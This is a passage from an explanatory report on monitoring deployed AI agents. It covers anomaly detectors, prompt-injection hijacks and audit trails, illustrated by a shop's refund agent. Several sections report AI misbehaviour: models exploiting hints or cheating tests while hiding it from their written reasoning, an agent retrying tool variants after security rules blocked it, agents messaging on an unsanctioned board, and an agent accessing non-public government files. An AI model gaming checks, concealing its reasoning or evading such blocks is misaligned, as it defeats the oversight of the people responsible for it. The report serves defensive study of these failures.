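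Detection carried over well to an unfamiliar kind of task. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a version trained without the household tasks scored 83.1 percent on them, and the full version scored 83.8 percent. But the version trained without them identified the faulty step in only 38.3 percent of cases, compared with 52.5 percent for the full version. A model twice the size did no better than the small one, so more computing power alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

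All the anomalies are artificial, which could inflate the results. A second model wrote everything after the altered step, so TrajAD may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing. People who checked 500 of the traces agreed with more than 94 percent of the labels. This shows that the planted errors were real errors, but not that agents make the same ones by themselves.

TrajAD's definition of an anomaly is also a poor fit for varied behaviour. It includes inefficient runs, meaning those where a shorter run would have reached the same outcome. By that standard, the shop's agent behaves abnormally whenever it looks for a recall notice, finds none and pays the refund. A company may want to know about wasted steps, but it should not report them to the people who look for attacks.

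### Failures that look like ordinary runs

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026) tested detectors on failures that an agent produced by itself. The agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, served simulated customers of an airline and a retailer in 660 runs. A run counted as a success if the database ended in the right state.

Most of the failures were omissions. A step put the customer's goal out of reach in only 66 of the 596 failed runs. In the others, the agent stopped too early, often by passing the customer to a human, and had done nothing irreversible.

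An omission is hard to detect because the remaining steps are ordinary. Suppose the shop's agent looks up the kettle customer, reads her order and tells her that a colleague will be in touch, but never issues the refund or informs a colleague. It would make the same two calls to answer a question about delivery, and the detector can't score a call that was never made. The agent's final message doesn't reveal the fault either, because handing the customer over is correct when the policy forbids what she wants.

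The study compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Repeated tool calls | 0.570 |
| Tool transitions absent from successful runs | 0.619 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.551 |
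| A language model's estimate that the run failed | 0.433 |
| The agent model's internal activations | 0.787 |

The repeated-call detector found repetition in only 27 percent of failed runs, because an agent that gives up early does not keep repeating calls. Run length helped identify failures in the airline tasks, where failed runs were longer, but not in the retail tasks, where they were slightly shorter. The language model judge classified 99 percent of runs as failures.

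The best detector uses activations, the numbers inside the agent's model, from just before the agent acts. It scored only 0.624 on failures where no tool had returned an error. A company that rents its model from a commercial supplier usually cannot see the activations.

The detector based on wording also depended heavily on the simulated customer. In one comparison, its score fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model wrote the customer's messages and the agent's settings stayed the same. A detector that works well with simulated customers may therefore work less well with real ones. Raising the agent's temperature had a smaller effect on the activation detector, whose score fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old baseline and recovered to 0.814 with a new one. Replacing the agent's model would be a much larger change.

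Failures are more common than attacks, so a detector's alarms are more likely to point to a failure than to an attack. A combined detector caught 63 percent of failures at a 10 percent false positive rate. At those rates, a quarter of a company's alarms would be real if 5 percent of its runs failed, but only 6 percent would be real if 1 percent failed. The study recommends using such scores to rank runs for human review. The shop could have staff read the 50 highest-scoring sessions each day, which keeps the workload constant whatever the false positive rate. Checking refund requests against the shop's records works better for omissions, because it looks directly for the missing call.

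### Unusual for the user or wrong for the task

Shavit compared behavioural detectors with the check against a plan that a model writes from each task's request. The detectors measured how often the user's agent called each tool, how varied the arguments were and how the calls were spaced in time, over a window of 20 calls. One detector compared these measurements with the session so far, and another compared them with the same user's earlier sessions.

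The test had three kinds of attack. In a hijack, a prompt injection added harmful calls to one or two tasks. In a takeover, someone else began using the agent mid-session. In a drift, the tasks gradually changed to those of another user. The thresholds were set so that each detector flagged 5 percent of harmless calls, so a detector that flagged calls at random would also catch 5 percent of the harmful ones.

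| Share of harmful calls caught | Hijack | Takeover | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the task's plan | 76.2% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| Comparison with the session so far | 11.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Comparison with the user's earlier sessions | 7.2% | 24.2% | 12.8% |

The other behavioural versions caught at most 12.1 percent of hijacked calls. One or two harmful calls hardly change the averages over a window of 20, and an injected email looks like any other if the measurements leave out the user's request. The plan includes the request, so the check can detect an email that the task did not need.

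The plan check doesn't help against a takeover, because the intruder's own requests produce the plan and the calls then match it. Behavioural detectors work better here, though they still missed three-quarters of the calls. Feeding the plan check's results into the behavioural detector reduced the share of takeover calls it caught from 24.2 to 19.5 percent.

These percentages come from the joined-up AgentDojo sessions of twelve simulated users, which limits what a company can infer from them. Several users had similar mixtures of tasks, which makes a takeover harder to notice than it might be between, say, an accountant and a salesperson. Real employees also have regular contacts and working hours, which the simulation lacked, and a detector that used these might do better on takeovers. The comparison with the session so far did little better than chance in sessions of about 20 calls instead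 of 51.

The weak result on hijacks seems more likely to hold elsewhere, because it follows from what the detectors measured. Behavioural detection could still work with better features. For example, attempts to email an address that isn't on any customer's file are rare in the shop whatever the task, and Shavit's detectors did not measure anything of this kind. The attacks were not designed to evade either method, so both would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about them.

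### Google's layered detector

Commercial products combine statistical checks that need little compute with a model that considers context. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a system with three layers. Statistical and small machine-learning detectors first scan every session and pick out the unusual ones. A language model then reads those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The third layer examines individual tool calls and their arguments.

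Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. Counting the calls is enough to detect it, but deciding whether it matters requires reading the conversation, since the user might be doing a stock check or copying the catalogue for a competitor.

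A second layer can remove many false alarms. Suppose the first pass is the detector from the start of this section, with 500 false alarms a day, and the model clears 95 percent of those and confirms 90 percent of the real attacks it receives. The shop would then have 25 false alarms a day, and about one alarm in 32 would be real. But the model only checks sessions that the first pass flags, so it might never check the five-call session with the unrequested refund, which scored close to average on length.

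These rates are invented, and Google Cloud's overview gives no real ones. The product was in private preview in September 2026, with access by request. Each finding includes a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions. Google was also working on a way for companies to define their own anomalies and test the definitions on past traffic, which would let them count false alarms before relying on a detector.

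The system analyses logs after the agent has acted, so it does not slow the agent down, but it cannot stop the call that triggered the alarm. The company must record the text of prompts and responses, which for the shop means storing customers' messages and giving the scanner access to them. The logs may also contain text planted by an attacker, so the company should test whether such text can stop the model that reads them from raising an alarm.

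### When harmless agents look like intruders

Agents also set off detectors designed to catch human intruders and malicious software. *When AI agents look like attackers*, by the security company Sophos, examines a week of data from June 2026 on programming agents running on customers' Windows computers. Sophos' rules blocked many of the agents' actions. Counted by machines affected, rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2 percent of the blocks, and rules against suspicious program execution accounted for 28.8 percent.

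In one case, Claude Code used a browser automation add-on and decrypted login data stored in the browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless because the agent was operating a browser session, but thieves use the same technique. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the official Python installer with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. When a rule blocked it, the agent tried variations and then switched to a second such tool, which another rule blocked. Sophos notes that this persistence used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now routinely show it too.

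Whether these were false alarms depends on the detector's purpose. Nobody was attacking, but a company may still not want an agent to decrypt saved passwords. Sophos therefore proposes tuning some rules to recognise known agents and keeping others as they are, because the actions they block are risky whoever performs them. It had already narrowed one rule, more than five years old, that matched a style of command formatting agents now produce. Sophos describes the week of data as a first pass. The figures show how the blocks were distributed but not how often agents cause them.

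A company may also want to detect agents that employees run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) shows why behaviour alone does not reliably identify them. An agent on an employee's computer keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands, but so does ordinary software that installs packages. The paper calls two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically and differ only in identity, such as which service they contact. A detector that uses only behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or falsely flags its twin.

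In one test, researchers ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads five times each on a single workstation. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every harmless twin. Their own program, which also checks whether the remote service is a known provider of language models, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs. It misses agents that run briefly between its hourly scans, and it detected an intermittent agent in about one scan in three.

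The sample is too small to estimate a false positive rate. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on nine independent harmless workloads, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its false positive rate would be 28 percent. The behavioural rules were also simple, and Canale and Soulis leave open whether finer measurements of timing and data volume would separate real agents from real automation.

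The argument about twins also applies to the shop's own agent. The agent can make identical calls for a £38 refund whether the customer asked for it or the instruction came from a web page. A detector can tell the two apart only if it also uses the customer's request, as Shavit's plan check does, or what the agent had read.

### What an alert should do

The shop should measure its own detector's error rates before letting alerts trigger any action. It can run the detector for two weeks and only count the alarms. If attacks are as rare as one session in 10,000, nearly all the alarms are false, so the share of sessions flagged is a good estimate of the false positive rate. To estimate the true positive rate, the shop has to stage attacks on a test system. If the detector catches 45 of 50, it probably catches between 78 and 97 percent of attacks of that kind, though new kinds may evade it more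 often.

The response can then depend on what a false alarm costs. Suppose pausing a harmless session costs the shop £5 in staff time and goodwill. At a 5 percent false positive rate, the shop pauses about 556 harmless sessions for each attack it catches, which costs nearly £2,800. That is more than pausing could save, because the gateway already limits refunds to £500 a session. At a 0.1 percent rate, the cost falls to about £56 per attack caught, and pausing is worthwhile if it prevents even one large refund.

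| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Suitable use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Almost nothing | Every alarm, for ranking and for spotting trends |
| Reduce permissions | A delay, if the customer needs the blocked action | Sessions with an alarm after the agent has read outside text |
| Ask a person | A few minutes of staff time | As many of the highest-ranked sessions as staff can read properly |
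| Pause the session | An interrupted customer | Rare signs of serious harm, such as repeated attempts to email an address not on file |

Reducing permissions is often the best compromise, because the agent can still answer questions. After an alarm, the gateway could require approval for refunds, turn off web search and allow only the fixed confirmation email. But if 60 percent of sessions involve a refund, 500 false alarms a day could lead to 300 approval requests. Almost all would be harmless, and staff would soon approve them by habit. If only one session in ten includes a web search, limiting this response to those sessions would cut the requests to about 30 a day, assuming false alarms are equally common in sessions with and without a search. The response would still cover instructions planted in web pages, but not attacks in a customer's own messages.

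The customer is sometimes the best person to ask about a flagged action. When Canale and Soulis's program finds an unregistered agent, it shows the employee a notice that they must acknowledge, but blocks nothing. Similarly, ordinary software in the shop could show the customer the question "Did you request a refund of £45 for your toaster?" before releasing a flagged payment. Answering takes a few seconds and would stop a refund that a web page had triggered. It would not stop a customer who is trying to cheat the shop, so large refunds would still need a supervisor.

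Liu and colleagues propose that TrajAD should halt the agent, return it to its state before the faulty step and let it try again. This suits a programming task where software can restore the files, but not the shop's emails and refunds, which software can't undo. TrajAD correctly identified the faulty step in only 54 percent of cases. An agent that tries again may also read the same poisoned page, so the shop would first have to remove that page from the context and block the site.

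An alarm that arrives too late for one session can still protect others. If an analysis like Google's shows that a recall page contains planted instructions, the shop can block the page for every session and look for earlier sessions that opened it. Grouping alarms by website, account or model version speeds up review, because one explanation may cover dozens of alarms.

Staff should record what they decide about each alarm so the shop can recalculate its error rates when the agent changes. The structural-baselines study also warns that a company could use a cheap detector to find failed runs and quietly discard them. It recommends keeping the alerts in the audit trail so reviewers can see if anyone has removed or filtered them.

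## What an audit trail can and cannot show

An audit trail is the lasting record of what an agent did, under whose authority, and the policy decisions that applied. Staff usually consult it when somebody complains, often weeks after the run ended.

Suppose a customer writes that her £180 coffee machine arrived cracked, and the shop's agent refunds her. Three weeks later she complains that she wanted a replacement, because the same machine now costs £220. A complete audit trail shows the shop what she asked for and whether the agent had permission to pay, but it gives only clues to why the agent paid her instead of passing her to staff.

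### What the record has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach: what the agent did, in what circumstances, whether it broke the policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. For the shop, that means storing at least the following:

| Part of the record | What the shop stores |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, word for word |
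| Identities | The signed-in customer, the agent's own identity and its owner |
| Delegation | Who passed the task to whom, and with what permissions |
| Versions | The model, the agent's instructions, the tool definitions and the policy |
| Context | The text the model received before each output |
| Tool calls | The tool, arguments, result and time, including errors and retries |
| Policy decisions | Allowed or refused, the rule responsible and the facts it used |
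| Approvals | Who approved what, what they saw, and how often the agent used the approval |

If the customer-service agent delegates a refund to a payments agent, a log of the payments agent's calls shows which agent paid the refund but not who started the task.

The context needs its own entry because it can differ from the conversation once the software has compressed it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite tests in which compression kept only 17 percent of users' constraints on average. If the customer had written "I don't want my money back" early in a long exchange and compression had removed it, the full conversation would make the agent look disobedient. Only the stored context would show that the sentence was missing from the model's input when it chose the refund.

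For the coffee machine, the trail might open with the customer's number (208), the versions of the agent and model, and policy version 31. The entries would follow:

| | Time | Who | Event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01:07 | Customer 208 | "My coffee machine arrived cracked. Please sort it out." | Message stored |
| 2 | 14:01:10 | Agent | `lookup_customer`, 208 | Allowed, record returned |
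| 3 | 14:01:13 | Agent | `read_order`, 1207 | Allowed, £180, delivered two days ago |
| 4 | 14:01:19 | Agent | `search_web`, recall notices | Allowed, one manufacturer's page, copy stored |
| 5 | 14:01:26 | Agent | `issue_refund`, order 1207, £180 | Refused by rule 12, no approval |
| 6 | 14:01:30 | Agent | `approve_refund`, order 1207, £180 | Allowed, question sent to supervisor |
| 7 | 14:05:02 | Supervisor 4 | Approves £180 on order 1207 | Approval A77, valid for one hour |
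| 8 | 14:05:06 | Agent | `issue_refund`, order 1207, £180 | Allowed by rule 12, first use of A77, paid |
| 9 | 14:05:11 | Agent | `send_email`, address on file | Allowed, sent |

The customer asked for neither a refund nor a replacement, and a supervisor approved exactly the payment the agent made. The refused attempt in entry 5 belongs in the trail even though no money moved. In an example from Nian and colleagues, the policy blocks an agent's first email, and the agent then gets approval for a changed version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary run from one in which the agent kept trying until something got through.

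Counting the uses of approval A77 is also useful because software that retries a step, or resumes after a crash, can act on a single approval several times, as Shah and Kathrotia describe.

Leaving out one field can make a whole rule impossible to check. Nian and colleagues state this formally. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that a rule $\pi$ needs, $S_\pi$ the steps that could bear on it, and $\hat F(s)$ the fields that the log $L$ holds for step $s$:

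$$\exists f\in F_\pi\ \ \forall s\in S_\pi:\ f\notin\hat F(s)\ \Rightarrow\ \pi(L)=\bot$$

The symbol $\bot$ means "undecidable from the record". If the shop's log left out order numbers, nobody could tell whether the approval in entry 7 was for the refund in entry 8, however many other events the log contained. Real logs often have such gaps. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study that used an automatic policy checker on recorded agent runs. The recordings rarely included approvals and never included times, so general rules flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs.

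### OpenTelemetry

Many companies record their agents' runs with OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines a common format for describing what programs do. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled values. Spans can nest, so the coffee-machine run would be one `invoke_agent` span containing a `chat` span for each model output and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

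OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines labels for the agent's name and version, the conversation's identifier, the temperature, and the numbers of input and output tokens. It has separate labels for the model the company requested and the model that generated the response, since a request for "gpt-4" may go to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". The shop should keep both, because only the second shows which version produced the refund.

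Two companies can follow the conventions and still store very different amounts of evidence. For an agent run, the conventions always require only the type of operation and the model's provider. They require the agent's version only if the software has it. Recording messages is opt-in, so the coffee-machine trail could be missing the customer's words unless somebody at the shop had switched recording on.

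The conventions are also unfinished, so labels may change and make it harder for a company to compare this year's trail with last year's. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move. Wang's employer, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that exports such records, but it cautiously advises companies to write down which version of the conventions their software uses and to test it against the system that stores the records.

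Adding the recording code also takes a lot of work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes having to find the right places in each agent framework, match the framework's operations to the conventions, and keep up with its changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this while engineers review the plan and the finished code.

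Shah and Kathrotia tested how far such records help an investigator. They built 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with a planted fault, such as an injected instruction with a false source label, a dropped constraint, or an approval used again after the software had rolled the run back. They then compared three kinds of record:

| What the record contains | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
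|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full record | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

The full record includes each time text enters or leaves the context, along with the text's source. It also includes approvals and how often the agent has used them. Without the links from text to source, the share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent.

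The researchers planted these faults themselves in controlled runs, and their record has a field for nearly every kind. Real faults would surely be harder to find. The low scores for ordinary spans are more informative, because they show that a company can follow the common format and still be unable to trace a misused approval. The shop can add its own labels for the policy version, the rule and the approval number.

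### What happened outside the record

A gateway does not capture planning, document searches or tools that run inside the agent's own software, as Wang notes, so those need their own recording code. A log of a tool's calls can also omit some of what the tool does. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that tools may operate outside an agent's monitoring boundary, and that someone could use them to extract data unnoticed.

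Agents may communicate through channels that nobody thought to record. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) cites METR and Redwood Research's investigation of an OpenAI evaluation in which roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. A record of one agent's tool calls would give an incomplete account of such an event, because other agents' messages influenced what that agent did.

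A missing entry is also ambiguous. If the trail contains no approval, the refund may not have been approved, or the software may have failed to write the entry. Nian and colleagues suggest recording the start and end of each phase, though they regard the measurement problem as open. If the trail has an entry for "approval requested" but none for "approval answered", staff at least know which phase to investigate.

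The best way to check an audit trail is often to compare it with records that someone else keeps. Every refund in the shop's trail should match a payment in the payment provider's statement. If a payment is missing from the trail, a person or program has bypassed the gateway. A refund that appears only in the trail may mean that a customer received an email about money that never arrived. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

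### Why the agent chose the refund

The trail does not show why the agent treated "Please sort it out" as a request for money. The manufacturer's page may have recommended refunds, the shop's instructions may have made them sound like the usual remedy, or the model may have sampled an unlikely token. Goli argues that without a record of what an agent read, investigators can reconstruct its actions but cannot reliably establish what influenced those actions. Even with that record, investigators have only a list of possible influences, because any word in the context could have contributed.

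The same difficulty arises in systems with several agents. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a benchmark of failures in such systems, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2 percent of cases. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) argue in *LEDGER* that even when every event in a long technical task is visible, reviewers still have to work out which ones mattered for the conclusion. To address this, they arrange the events in a graph.

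Staff might hope to settle the matter by running the agent again. "Replay" can mean two different procedures here, and they answer different questions.

In the first, software feeds the stored model outputs and tool results back in order, without calling the model or any tool, so the shop gets the same nine entries every time. The shop can use this to test a new gateway rule against old calls, as Yu and colleagues did when they found the reversed rule about overdue bills. It can also expose a fault in the code around the model. But the model makes no choices during the replay, so the shop learns nothing about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

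The second procedure sends the customer's message to the model again. It has to use simulated tools, or the shop will pay a second refund. The simulation can return the stored results as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the agent looks up a different order this time, the trail contains no result for that call, and somebody has to invent one or fetch today's data.

Rerunning the agent may also give a different result, because the model is non-deterministic. Even with the same seed, OpenTelemetry describes requests only as "more likely" to return the same result. And the supplier may have withdrawn the model version by the time the customer complains.

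Even the stored context is sometimes incomplete. To save time, a server can use a KV cache, which stores intermediate calculations on text the model has already read. If the software abandons part of a run and removes its text from the context, the calculations may stay in the cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven openly available model families in which leftover calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request did not contain the discarded text. An engineer who replayed the recorded request on a clean server would not reproduce those decisions. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case, so the trail should record when the software rolls back a run and whether it reset the cache. The problem should be rarer on services that keep no such state between requests.

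Fresh runs are more useful when there are many of them. Suppose the shop runs the coffee-machine request 100 times with the manufacturer's page and 100 times with a neutral page. The agent pays a refund 80 times with the manufacturer's page and 30 times without it, so the page clearly makes refunds more likely. If the page never prevents a refund that would otherwise have happened, then it caused about 50 of the 80 refunds, or 62 percent. The page was therefore probably a cause of the disputed refund, but the shop cannot be sure, because the agent also paid refunds in 30 of the 100 runs without the page. The estimate applies only to the model version and settings used in the test.

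This kind of experiment is often more useful to the shop than an explanation of the one disputed run. If vague complaints about damage lead to a refund in most runs, the shop can instruct the agent to ask customers which remedy they want.

### The agent's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the shop can store that text with the trail. Before entry 5, the model might have written that the customer reports damage, so the policy allows a refund. The model generated this text too, and it can leave out something that influenced the decision.

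*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) measured how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, or an answer key in the question's hidden data. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

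A second experiment trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 percent of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

The 25 percent figure can be used to judge what silence is worth. Suppose the shop thinks there is an even chance that the manufacturer's page influenced the refund. The model mentions the page in a quarter of the cases where it was influential and never otherwise. If the reasoning says nothing about the page, the probability of influence is

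$$\frac{0.5\times0.75}{0.5\times0.75+0.5\times1}\approx 0.43$$

If the page is not mentioned, the estimate therefore falls only from 50 to 43 percent. A mention would be much stronger evidence, although a stated reason may have had no effect on the model's action.

Both models in this experiment are now old, and multiple-choice hints are a hard case for written reasoning, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. Later work looked at harder tasks. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model has much more trouble hiding what it is doing when it needs written steps to work something out. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), monitors that read the reasoning generally did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs,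 and longer reasoning tended to be easier to monitor.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), an earlier OpenAI study, examined a programming model that had learned to cheat on its tests in two ways. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95 percent of the cheating, compared with 60 percent for one that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The value of the reasoning text therefore depends partly on how the supplier trained the model, which the shop cannot check.

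A refund decision takes little reasoning, so it resembles the hints more than the difficult tasks. The shop should treat the model's reasoning as a source of leads. If the reasoning mentions an instruction to refund every customer, staff should look for that instruction in the stored web page, but they should read the page even if the reasoning mentions nothing unusual. Shah and Kathrotia use ordinary software to write every record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

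Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, which leaves out more than the original does. The shop should label such an entry as a summary so nobody later mistakes it for the original.

### Protecting the log from the agent and from staff

An agent that can change its own log can destroy evidence without malicious intent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security updates and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch on all machines and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

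In the shop, the gateway should write the entries to a separate store for which the agent has no credentials. That protects entries from the agent, but a member of staff with access to the store could still change the £180 in entry 8 to £18. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short code that changes completely if the text changes. Each entry $r_i$ gets a code that also depends on the previous entry's code:

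$$h_i=H(h_{i-1}\,\|\,r_i)$$

The double bar joins the two texts. Changing entry 8 changes $h_8$, which then no longer matches the stored $h_9$. Someone who controls the whole log store can still recalculate every later code, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The shop therefore needs to sign the entries with a key that the log store's administrators do not have, and regularly give a copy of the latest code to someone outside the shop.

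Nian and colleagues grade this protection in four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed offered any tamper evidence. Their own tool checks each call before it runs and writes signed, chained records. Together, these steps added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call, which is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model commonly takes to respond. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another such log, which can also publish its codes on a public ledger. Shah and Kathrotia report that it detected edits, deletions and reordering in tests with artificial data, using about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

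A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, and the entry may have been false when written. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a program relied on labels inside the tools' results to tell where text came from, and adding a single line with a fake label got most of the attacks past it. Tying each result to the call that produced it fixed this weakness. The shop's software should likewise take the source of a web page from its own record of the request, never from the page.

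The shop also depends on records that other companies keep. Its own trail can record the model version but not how the supplier made the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log of fine-tuning, deployment and monitoring that could supply this information. The shop could usefully ask its supplier for such a log when an update has changed the agent's behaviour.

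### Volume and private data

Short entries take up little space. Shah and Kathrotia's entries average 524 bytes, so a system that logs nine per conversation and handles 1,000 conversations a day would store about 1.7 gigabytes a year.

The text takes up much more space. In the coffee-machine run, the model received its context eight times, once for each of its seven tool calls and once for the closing message. If each context had about 8,000 tokens, or 32 kilobytes, the shop would store 256 kilobytes per conversation and about 93 gigabytes a year. Most of this is repetition, because each context contains the previous one plus the latest result. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash might reduce the total to around 15 gigabytes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the same repetition makes meaningful signals hard to find in agents' logs, and they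 recommend storage-efficient methods that lose no critical information.

A retail company can afford to store 93 gigabytes. Privacy is the bigger problem, because the stored text contains customers' names, addresses, orders and complaints. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an older version of the conventions, gives privacy as one reason recording software must let users turn off the capture of prompts and outputs. But if the shop turns capture off, it can no longer show what the coffee-machine customer asked for.

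A middle course is to keep the full text separate from the log entries. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing such records, describes storing large content elsewhere with a reference in the span, and filtering out sensitive data before the records reach its service. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers, and an encrypted or access-controlled store for the full text. A keyed hash prevents anyone without the key from hashing a list of known email addresses and looking for matches.

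This arrangement lets the shop delete private text without breaking the hash chain, because the chain covers the entry and a keyed hash of the message, while the message itself is in the other store. After the shop deletes the message at the end of its retention period, staff can still confirm that the agent paid £180 with approval A77, but they can no longer confirm what the customer wrote.

European privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with this, and that they have not established which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit. The shop therefore has to choose which conversations to keep in full. It could keep the full text of those that led to a refund or a refused call, and only the short entries for questions about delivery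 times. It would then lack the full text if one of the delivery conversations later turned out to matter.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which a system may present a risk. They must also allow its provider (roughly, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the organisation using it to monitor how it works. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise.

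The Act treats two main groups of AI systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, access to essential services, policing and border control, with some exceptions. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and machinery.

According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for the Annex III uses days before they were due to apply. As the law stands in December 2026, those duties apply from 2 December 2027, a date that AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, also gives. For AI built into the Annex I products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

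An agent that answers questions about orders and pays refunds is not on the list, so these logging duties would not apply to the shop's agent. They probably would if the shop used an agent to rank job applicants, or to decide, based on customers' creditworthiness, who may pay in instalments. The category depends on the system's purpose, so adding one tool and one task to an existing agent could bring it under the rules.

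Complying with Article 12 would not guarantee a useful audit trail. The article states the purposes logs must serve but, except for certain biometric systems, does not list the fields they must contain. It does not expressly mention policy versions or approvals. Technical standards may fill in the details, and Data Protection Report notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to publish them.

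The six-month minimum is a sensible starting point even for a company outside the law's scope, because problems can take a long time to surface. Goli describes an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. The affected agency received notice on 10 September, twelve weeks later. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days would by then have had no logs of the access left to examine.

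## What decision maps can and cannot show

A decision map combines many runs into a tree or graph, with branches where they can differ, whereas an audit trail describes each run separately. A person draws a designed map before the agent starts work to set out the routes it must follow, while software builds a discovered map from traces afterwards to show the routes it took.

Suppose the shop collects 100 runs in which a customer reported a broken kettle. In 80 of them, the agent looked up the customer, read the order, paid the refund and emailed her. In 12, it also searched for a recall notice after reading the order, and in 5 it searched before reading the order. In the other 3, it read the order, found a recall and emailed her the manufacturer's offer of a new kettle instead of paying. The two maps might look like this:

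| After this step | Designed map: the agent must | Discovered map: in 100 runs, the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Look up the customer | Looked up the customer (100) |
| `lookup_customer` | Read the order | Read the order (95) or searched the web (5) |
| `read_order` | Pay if the refund is within the limits, otherwise pass the case to staff | Paid (85) or searched the web (15) |
| `search_web` | (not on the map) | Paid (12), read the order (5) or sent an email (3) |
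| `issue_refund` | Send an email | Sent an email (97) |
| `send_email` | Stop | Stopped (100) |

The discovered map shows frequencies but does not restrict the agent. The designed map restricts the agent only if software enforces it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) points out that if the shop only copies the map into the agent's instructions, the agent may still swap tools, reorder steps or build a different workflow for the same goal.

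### Fixing the whole route or a few steps

AWS objects that hard-coding a workflow defeats the purpose of using a language model, because the result is a traditional application with a language-model interface. The designed map above has no route for a customer who would prefer a replacement, or who asks about a recall halfway through. Adding routes soon becomes unwieldy. If customers can interrupt any step of a ten-step workflow with four kinds of question, the map needs 80 more arrows, one out and one back for each combination of step and question.

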